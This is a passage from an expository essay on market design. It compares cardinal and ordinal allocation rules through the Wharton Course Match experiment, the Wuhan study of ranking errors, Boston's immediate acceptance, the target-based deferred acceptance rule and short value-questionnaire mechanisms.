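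The students' own choices favored the new rule narrowly on the schedules themselves (p = 0.094 in a one-sided test) and more clearly on envy (p = 0.022). More students preferred the new rule's schedules in six of the eight sessions, and the other two were ties. The new rule's advantage looks far larger when measured by the numbers students reported, but that measure is biased in its favor. The rule picks schedules that score well on those same numbers, including the ones a student got wrong, so a student who overstates her value for a course is more likely to get it.

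Students had no stake in these choices, since Wharton would not let the experiment determine their real schedules. Budish and Kessler expected this to make the answers noisier, which would hide some of the new rule's advantage. The form also caused some errors. For example, students could not use it to express a preference for a schedule spread evenly over the week, and contradictions were somewhat more common when the lower-scoring schedule had a convenient timetable. Students with above-median grades had slightly fewer contradictions.

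Wharton adopted the rule and started using it in autumn 2013. It trained students to think about how strongly they preferred one course to another, extended the tool beyond ten schedules, and showed everyone the final prices, because students in the experiment had found the procedure opaque. The school's surveys improved between the last year of the auction and the first year of Course Match:

| Share of students who | Auction, 2013 | Course Match, 2014 |
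|---|---|---|
| called the system effective or very effective | 24% | 53% |
| agreed that it allows a fair allocation of classes | 28% | 65% |
| were satisfied with their schedule | 45% | 64% |

Popular courses were also spread more evenly. The share of students who got none of the 20 most popular courses fell from 32 to 13 percent, and the share with three or more fell from 5 percent to zero. These comparisons are between different years and cannot separate the effect of the rule from that of the training that came with it. Budish also has a financial interest in the result because he is a director and part-owner of the company Wharton later set up to sell the system.

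Most importantly, the experiment compared two rules that both use numbers. The students' reports were good enough for one rule to outperform the other, an auction that rewarded strategic bidding, but the experiment does not show that it would also outperform a rule that asks only for rankings. Soumalias and colleagues simulated that comparison with errors of realistic size and found only a small average advantage for Course Match.

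### Errors in rankings

The case for rankings assumes that people can at least rank correctly. Budish and Kessler cite an experiment by Alex Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek in which 23.3 percent of participants failed to report five objects in the right order, even though the researchers had told participants their preferences and the rule was strategy-proof. Pycia and Troyan (2023) mention growing evidence that people misreport even when honesty is always in their interest.

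Hakimov and Khanna (2025), in *Complexity Beyond Incentives*, measured such errors with 810 students at Wuhan University. The students competed in groups of 27 for 27 university programmes with one place each. Each programme combined one of three universities, one of three fields and one of three tuition levels. Each student received an on-screen calculator and a formula that turned these features into a score, so the researchers knew everyone's true ranking. Students earned 160 yuan for getting their best programme and 5 yuan less for each step down their ranking. Every student played 12 rounds with new formulas.

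In some rounds the university mattered far more than the field, and the field far more than tuition, so a student could rank programmes with little calculation. In others the features carried similar weight, or the importance of tuition depended on the university. Hakimov and Khanna also divided the students into five groups with different tasks. The table shows how often a student's report or choice identified the best programme still available when her turn came, and how far the group's total earnings fell short of what honest and correct reports would have produced.

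| Task | Picked the best available programme | Loss in total earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Rank all 27, with pay for accuracy only | 76.7% | 5.9% |
| Rank all 27 for a serial dictatorship | 55.8% | 8.8% |
| Rank universities, fields and tuition levels separately | 47.8% | 9.1% |
| Do the same and give each feature a weight | 49.9% | 8.6% |
| Choose in turn from the programmes left | 84.3% | 1.9% |

The researchers worked out the results for the students paid for accuracy by running simulated lotteries on their rankings. These students had nothing to gain from ranking strategically, so their errors come from the difficulty of the task. They put about 11 percent of pairs of programmes, or about 39 of 351, in the wrong order. They picked the best available programme 92 percent of the time when one feature dominated, but only about 70 percent when they had to weigh features against each other.

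Students made many more errors when the same kind of list was used for a real allocation. Under the serial dictatorship, they put 37 percent of pairs in the wrong order, compared with the 50 percent expected from random ordering. Because the rule was strategy-proof, Hakimov and Khanna attribute the extra errors largely to students who misunderstood it and tried to manipulate it. Accuracy was lowest among students in the middle of the picking order, at 44 to 50 percent, compared with about 77 percent for those near the front.

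Shorter forms did not improve accuracy. One form asked people to rank the three features separately, so they ordered three short lists instead of 27 programmes. The computer then built the full ranking by assuming that university comes before field and field before tuition. This form was about as accurate as the full list when the assumption was true (65 percent against 64 percent) and less accurate when it was false. Asking for weights as well, a modest request for how strongly people prefer things, lowered accuracy to 58 percent even in the easy rounds.

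People who chose in turn did best, even better than the group paid only for accuracy. Part of their advantage comes from incentives, because someone who picks from what is left can see that strategizing won't help. The rest comes from shorter lists, since choices became more accurate as the number of remaining programmes fell. But when more than 25 programmes were left, the group paid for accuracy did better.

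The errors also affected other people. A student who passes over the best programme available leaves it for someone behind her in the order, and then has reason to envy that person. Such envy affected 44 percent of students under the ordinary serial dictatorship and 16 percent when they chose in turn.

The Wharton and Wuhan figures measure different things, because Wuhan students had to calculate preferences assigned to them, while Wharton students had to consult their own. Ranking three rooms that one has visited is also much easier than ranking 27 programmes from a formula. But the results undermine the assumption that rankings contain no reporting errors, which the section on small misreports used in its most favourable calculation for rankings. An organiser has to compare the errors in both kinds of report for her own participants and objects.

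Choosing in turn also suits people who don't know their preferences yet, because they need to investigate only what is still available. Hakimov and Khanna cite research on German university admissions by Julien Grenet, Yinghua He and Dorothea Kübler, who found that a procedure with several rounds of offers helps applicants form their preferences. Pseudomarkets have no equally simple step-by-step version, because people who bought their own chances would have to choose again whenever prices changed.

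### Checks before trusting the numbers

An organiser can run a pilot, with the real objects and her planned form, to test whether people can supply the numbers. For three objects, the pilot could work like this.

1. **Collect the reports.** Ask each person for a ranking and a middle value.
2. **Check the numbers against choices.** If someone reports θ = 0.6, she should prefer b for sure to a lottery with a 50 percent chance of a and a 50 percent chance of c. She should also prefer a lottery with a 70 percent chance of a and a 30 percent chance of c to b for sure. A wrong answer to either question suggests an error of at least 0.1. Repeating this at other distances from 0.6 gives an estimate of how large the errors are.
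3. **Include questions that the ranking settles.** Anyone who ranks a over b over c should prefer (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Wrong answers here have nothing to do with θ, so they show how often people make mistakes in any case.
4. **Repeat some questions later.** If many people change their answers, the choices are too noisy to say much about the numbers.
5. **Test expected utility.** Take a choice between b for sure and a lottery over a and c, then cut the chances of a and b to a quarter in both options. People who switch have no single θ to report.
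6. **Ask for the numbers again after people learn more,** for instance after they visit the rooms. If the rankings stay the same and θ moves a lot, people did not know their intensities the first time.
7. **Compare the outcomes.** Run the cardinal rule on the numbers and an ordinal rule on the rankings, then ask each person which of her two lotteries she prefers.

The test for sensitivity to small misreports can use the error sizes from step 2 directly. These sizes matter more than the share of people who make errors, because a rule may work well despite many small mistakes but badly with a few large ones near a cut-off.

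An organiser could model the repeated questions on two experiments. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) showed people 15 menus of two to four lotteries, each five times, in random order, and let them answer "I'm not choosing now". *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) asked people to choose between lotteries and, in a separate part, to value them against a list of sure payments. This second design can reveal preference reversals, in which someone chooses one lottery but puts a higher value on the other. If an organiser finds many reversals, the answers depend on how she asks, and she should find out which form of question best predicts what people choose.

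Letting people decline to choose is useful because a forced answer can hide indecision. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) looked for signs of indecision, such as hedging and going back and forth, in interviews where people compared pairs of options. Of 20 participants, 18 showed at least one sign, and 8 showed signs on at least two of the three questions. Wharton's students had no way to say that two schedules were equally good, so some of the 17 who changed their answers may have been indifferent.

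The comparison in step 7 is the most informative, and the Wharton experiment lacked it because it had no ordinal rule. The organiser should judge the outcomes by people's choices rather than their reported numbers, which overstated the new rule's advantage at Wharton.

People will take more care if their answers affect what they receive. In the experiment on menus of lotteries, each participant played out the lottery she had chosen in one randomly selected decision. An organiser can do the same when she has a few spare rooms or places to give away. If she can't, she should expect noisier answers than in the real allocation, and if a pilot shows large errors, she should run a second one with better training before giving up on numbers.

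## Asking for a little more than a ranking

People make errors when they report full sets of numbers, so it helps to know how many numbers an organiser needs. For the trio, she only has to find out that person 3 minds getting b much less than the other two do. Several designs collect about that much information.

### Gambling on a first choice

Until 2005, Boston assigned pupils to public schools by a rule much like the one Harvard used in 1977. Economists call Boston's rule immediate acceptance, or the Boston mechanism. Schools fill their seats from first choices, then second choices, and so on, and every acceptance is final. If too many students rank a school in the same position, it takes those with the highest priority and breaks ties by lottery.

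A family that lists a popular school first and loses may find that its second choice has also filled up. Listing the popular school is therefore a gamble, and the families most willing to take it are those who care least about the second school. Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda (2011), in *Resolving Conflicting Preferences in School Choice*, argue that this makes the lists informative. An example from Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues has three schools with one seat each and no priorities:

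| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students 1 and 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Student 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

An ordinal rule that treats the students alike gives each of them a one-third chance of each object, which is worth 1/3 to everyone. Under immediate acceptance, students 1 and 2 do best to list a first whatever the others do, because even a one-third chance of a is worth more to them than b for sure. If student 3 also lists a first, her expected value is 1/3. If she lists b first, she gets it for sure, which is worth 0.4 to her. Students 1 and 2 then each get a with probability 1/2, which is also worth 0.4 to each of them. All three gain, and the outcome is the pseudomarket's first equilibrium for these students, even though they report only rankings.

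Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues prove a general version. If all students have the same ranking, schools have no priorities, and students with the same values behave alike, then in equilibrium every student does at least as well as she would with an equal chance of every seat. This is because any student could pick another participant at random and submit the list that a student with that participant's values would submit. Averaged over all such picks, she would have an equal chance of every seat, so the list she prefers must be at least as good.

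### When the gamble misfires

Student 3's best list depends on θ, her value for her middle choice, b. If the other two students list a first, she should list b first when θ is greater than (1 + θ)/3, her expected value from listing a first. This holds when θ is above 1/2. In the trio, if her θ falls from just above 1/2 to just below it, she switches to listing a first and loses almost nothing, but the expected values of students 1 and 2 each fall from 0.5 to 0.4.

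Her list also depends on what she expects the others to do. If she thinks that each of them will list a first with probability p and b first otherwise, the cut-off is (2 − p)/(1 + p). Someone with θ = 0.6 should list b first if she is certain that both others will list a first. If she thinks p is 0.8, the cut-off rises to 2/3 and she should list a first. An error in her beliefs about the others can therefore change her list even when she knows her own preferences.

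Suppose each person's middle value θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and each knows only her own. In equilibrium, the cut-off is about 0.73. Someone with θ near 0 expects 0.45 instead of the 0.33 from equal thirds, and someone with θ near 1 expects 0.78 instead of 0.67, but a person at the cut-off does no better than under equal thirds. Total value averages 1.5 under equal thirds and 1.67 under immediate acceptance, while the largest possible total averages 1.75. Immediate acceptance therefore achieves 68 percent of the possible gain over equal thirds.

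This assumes that everyone strategizes well. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006) found that some Boston parents paid close attention to how many seats schools had, while others appeared not to. As many as a fifth of applicants listed two oversubscribed schools first and second, which wasted their second choice, although some may reasonably have expected one of the schools to have room.

Naive students, who always list their true ranking, can benefit when others report strategically. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues double their example to six students and two seats per school, with one strategic and one naive student of each kind. The strategic student of the third kind takes a seat at b, so only five students compete for a. This raises the expected utility of the naive students of the first two kinds from 0.33 to 0.36. The naive student of the third kind falls to 0.32, because she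 competes for a when she should have listed b first.

As the section on losses explained, having a private school to fall back on also makes a family more willing to gamble. *Allocating Students to Schools* gives student 3 such a fallback. If it is worth more than 0.2 to her, she lists school a first, which leaves students 1 and 2 with only a one-third chance each of getting in.

### What priorities change

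In *Comparing school choice mechanisms by interim and ex-ante welfare*, Troyan (2012) shows that the gain for everyone can disappear when schools give some students priority. In his example, all three students rank a, b, c, and only student 1 has priority, at school b. Each student's θ is low with probability 0.9 and high otherwise.

Under deferred acceptance, which Boston adopted in 2005, students apply to their first choice, each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority, and the rest apply to their next choice. A school drops a student it is holding if someone with higher priority applies later. Student 1 can therefore try for a without giving up her claim to b, so she gets a with probability 1/3 and b otherwise.

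Under immediate acceptance, her priority at b is useless if somebody else lists b first and she does not. If her θ is above 0.80, she prefers to list b first and get it for sure. At a θ of 0.9, this gives her 0.9, while deferred acceptance would give her 0.93. The other two students, who have no priority to protect, switch from a to b at a θ of 0.51. So the same small change in θ can alter one student's list and leave another's unchanged, depending on where they live.

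Troyan proves that such losses are possible whenever some student is guaranteed a place at one school but not at another, which is common where schools favour their own neighbourhood. But he also shows that if students all have the same ranking and evaluate the rule before they know their own values or priorities, immediate acceptance is at least as good for them as any strategy-proof rule that uses only rankings and priorities and treats people alike. This is a reason for a district to use immediate acceptance if it wants to raise average welfare over many years, but a family that has already bought a house next to school b can still be worse off.

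Some of the gains go to families with little priority. In a six-student example from Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues, a student who lives near the worst school has a 1/5 chance of getting into the best one under deferred acceptance. Under immediate acceptance the chance rises to 1/4, because others give up their chance at the best school to protect a place elsewhere. Another student, who lives near the best school but outside its priority zone, is worse off under immediate acceptance.

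### A ranking and one target

At a public hearing in 2004, a Boston parent objected that the new system would take away "the little power that parents have to prioritize". *Expanding "Choice" in School Choice* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda, 2015) proposes a rule, choice-augmented deferred acceptance, that would return some of that power. It lets people influence only how schools break ties.

1. Each student ranks the schools and names one of them as a target.
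2. The organiser draws two random orders of the students, a target order and a regular order.
3. Each school sorts its applicants by priority. Within a priority group, students who targeted the school come first, in the target order, and the rest follow in the regular order.
4. The organiser runs deferred acceptance with the rankings and these lists.

Suppose students 1, 3 and 4 target school A, and students 2 and 5 target school B. The target order is 3, 5, 2, 1, 4 and the regular order is 3, 4, 1, 2, 5. School A's list is then 3, 1, 4, 2, 5, and school B's is 5, 2, 3, 4, 1. The regular order gives a student who was unlucky at her target another chance at other schools.

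An honest ranking is always best, whatever target a student names, because the schools' lists don't depend on the students' rankings, so only the choice of target is strategic. In the trio, persons 1 and 2 target a and toss a coin for it, while person 3 targets b and gets it. With three people who share a ranking, the target rule gives the same lotteries as immediate acceptance in every case, so it has the same cut-offs and achieves the same 68 percent of the possible gain.

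The two rules differ when someone guesses wrongly. Suppose person 3 expects competition for a and hedges with b, but the other two both turn out to rank c first, b second and a third. Under immediate acceptance, she lists b first and gets it, and the person who loses the draw for c gets a, their last choice. Under the target rule, she still applies to a first and gets it because nobody else applies, and the person who loses the draw for c gets b. In Troyan's example, the target rule lets student 1 target a and still be sure of b, because a target never overrides a priority.

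### How much one target achieves

Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues explain the gain by comparing targets with prices. In a very large version of the trio's market, two students target a for each of its seats, so targeting a gives a 1/2 chance of a place. One student targets b for each of its seats, so targeting b guarantees a place. These numbers of students per seat, 2 and 1, equal the pseudomarket's prices. The paper proves that, in very large markets without priorities, students cannot all gain by trading their chances among the oversubscribed schools, meaning those that at least as many students target as there are seats. If all schools but one are oversubscribed, the whole assignment is ex ante efficient. Deferred acceptance with a single lottery almost never achieves efficiency among more than two schools at a time.

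The comparison with prices doesn't hold for the other schools, because a student can get into one of them either by targeting it or by being rejected elsewhere. A single target also gives too little information to separate people whose values are close. If three people have middle values of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, all of them target a and get a one-third chance at each school, although the third person and the others could gain by trading chances. When everyone has the same ranking, the rule improves on deferred acceptance only if some students would rather have the second-best school for sure than a random place.

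Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues simulated 100 students and five schools with 20 seats each. Each student's value for a school combined a part common to all students with a personal part. For each mix of the two, they drew 100 sets of values and ran 2,000 lotteries per set (online appendix). The target rule gave a higher average value than deferred acceptance whether the common part made up none of the value or 90 percent of it. Its lead grew as students' values became more alike, until they were so alike that there was little left to trade. Both rules gave about the same number of students their first choice, so much of the gain came from giving those places to the students who valued them most. The target rule also did better in markets with priorities, and even when every student naively named her favourite school as her target.

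Adding a second target can help or hurt. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues give two examples with four schools, in which three quarters of the students are of one kind and the rest are of another.

| Values for the four schools | One target | Two targets |
|---|---|---|
| First example: majority 20, 4, 1, 0 | 6.25 | 6.42 |
| First example: minority 20, 3, 2, 0 | 6.25 | 6.50 |
| Second example: majority 12, 2, 1, 0 | 4.33 | 3.75 |
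| Second example: minority 8, 4, 3, 0 | 4.00 | 4.25 |

In the first example, everyone uses their only target on the best school, and a second target lets the minority show that it likes the third school. In the second example, when each student has one target, the minority takes the second school and leaves the best one to the majority. With a second target as a fallback, the minority also competes for the best school, and the average falls.

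Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues also suggest two safeguards against poor guesses. The organiser can announce how many students have targeted each school and let students revise their targets until few are still changing them. She can also let students opt out of the target rule. She then runs ordinary deferred acceptance for everybody, gives those who opted out the places they get, and uses the target rule for the remaining students and seats. Nobody does worse than under deferred acceptance, because anyone can opt out and face the same lottery as under that rule.

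### A few questions about values

An organiser can ask people for one or two values instead of inferring how strongly they feel from their choice of school. *The Distortion of Prior-Independent b-Matching Mechanisms* (2026) proves that no ordinal rule can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the largest possible total value, even when the organiser knows how people's values are distributed.

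The proof uses a market with 100 people and 100 objects. Each person values each object at 1 with probability 1 in 10,000 and at 0 otherwise, so on average about one person in the group has an object she wants. She can't be identified from the rankings. Only about 63 different objects come first in 100 random rankings, so at most about 63 people can get their favourite, and she is among them about 63 percent of the time. Asking each person whether her favourite is worth 1 to her would identify the right person, but if saying yes improves the chance of getting it, everyone has a reason to say yes.

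*The Distortion of Stable Matching* (2026) counts the questions needed in a related problem where both sides have preferences, as workers and firms do. A matching is stable if no two participants would both rather have each other than their assigned partners. One stable matching is best for all the workers and another is best for all the firms. The better of these two has at least half the total value of any stable matching, and one question per person is enough to identify it. To guarantee more than half, the number of questions per person must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of people if later questions can depend on earlier answers, and in proportion to the number of people if they cannot.

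*The Distortion of Stable Matching* notes that asking a few questions also greatly improves the guarantees when only one side has preferences, as in the allocation of rooms. These guarantees assume accurate answers but don't give people a reason to answer accurately. Truthful rules are still subject to the earlier limit and can't guarantee more than a share of order 1/√n of the largest total.

### One question with an honest answer

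In a small group, a rule can use the answer to one question beyond the ranking without rewarding lies. Suppose the organiser knows that three people all rank a over b over c.

1. She asks each person whether she would rather have b for sure than a coin toss between a and c.
2. She gives b to a random person among those who said yes, or among all three if nobody did.
3. The other two toss a coin for a.

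| Others who say yes | Lottery from saying yes | Lottery from saying no |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 1, 0) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
| One | (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) | (1/2, 0, 1/2) |
| Both | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/2, 0, 1/2) |

Every lottery in the table gives a and c equal chances, so a person with θ above 1/2 wants the highest possible chance of b, and one with θ below 1/2 wants the lowest. Saying yes always raises a person's chance of b, so the honest answer is best whatever the others say. Everyone also does at least as well as with a one-third chance of each object. In the trio, only person 3 says yes, and the values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8.

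If middle values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this rule captures 75 percent of the possible gain. It is not ex ante efficient, because people with values of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 all say no. It also requires the organiser to know the ranking already. If the organiser had to ask for it, and always gave b to the only person who ranked it first, someone with θ = 0.8 who expected both others to say yes could claim to prefer b to a. That person would get b for sure, worth 0.8, instead of equal thirds, worth 0.6.

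A finer scale helps only if people answer honestly. Suppose the organiser divides the range of θ into m equal steps, asks people for their step, and gives b to a random person on the highest step reported. If everyone is honest, she captures a share 1 − 1/m² of the possible gain, which is 89 percent with three steps, 94 percent with four and 99 percent with ten. But everybody with θ above 1/2 wants as much of b as possible and would claim the top step, while everybody below 1/2 would claim the bottom one, so the extra steps would add no information. To get honest answers on a finer scale, the organiser has to offer lotteries with different mixtures of a and c, as the smooth formula of Ehlers and colleagues does, and then fit the three people's lotteries together.

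### Comparing the three designs

| | Immediate acceptance | Ranking and one target | One question, with a known ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people submit | A list, sometimes strategic | An honest ranking and a strategic target | An honest yes or no |
| What they have to predict | Others' lists | Others' targets | Nothing |
| Share of the possible gain, three people with evenly spread θ | 68% | 68% | 75% |
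| Cut-off for θ in that market | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

The three designs are equally sensitive to small misreports if the other two people both have θ = 0.2. In each design, person 3's chance of b jumps from 1/3 to 1 at θ = 1/2, so errors of up to 0.05 in her judgement of θ move about 0.017 of probability on average. This is between the earlier figures of 0.008 for random serial dictatorship and 0.025 for the pseudomarket. The averages for the three designs leave out errors that reverse a ranking. A ten-step scale would put nine people in ten within 0.05 of a cut-off, compared with one in ten for a single question.

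The single question also lets people choose between two concrete options instead of stating a number. Budish and Kessler used this kind of choice to check the numbers that Wharton's students reported. People who violate independence could still give a misleading answer. For example, someone may prefer b for sure to the coin toss because she likes certainty, yet prefer the coin toss to the lottery (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), which she may get if she says yes.

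For a school district, the assumption of a known common ranking is the more serious limitation, because families disagree about schools and many have priorities. Immediate acceptance and the target rule can both be used in those conditions, but there is less evidence about their gains. *Allocating Students to Schools* notes that theorists do not know how far the gain from immediate acceptance extends to students with different rankings. The theorem for the target rule allows different rankings but not priorities, so the support for using the rule with priorities comes from simulations. The pseudomarket with priorities from He and colleagues uses much more information than a single target provides, but families would have to report that information as numbers.
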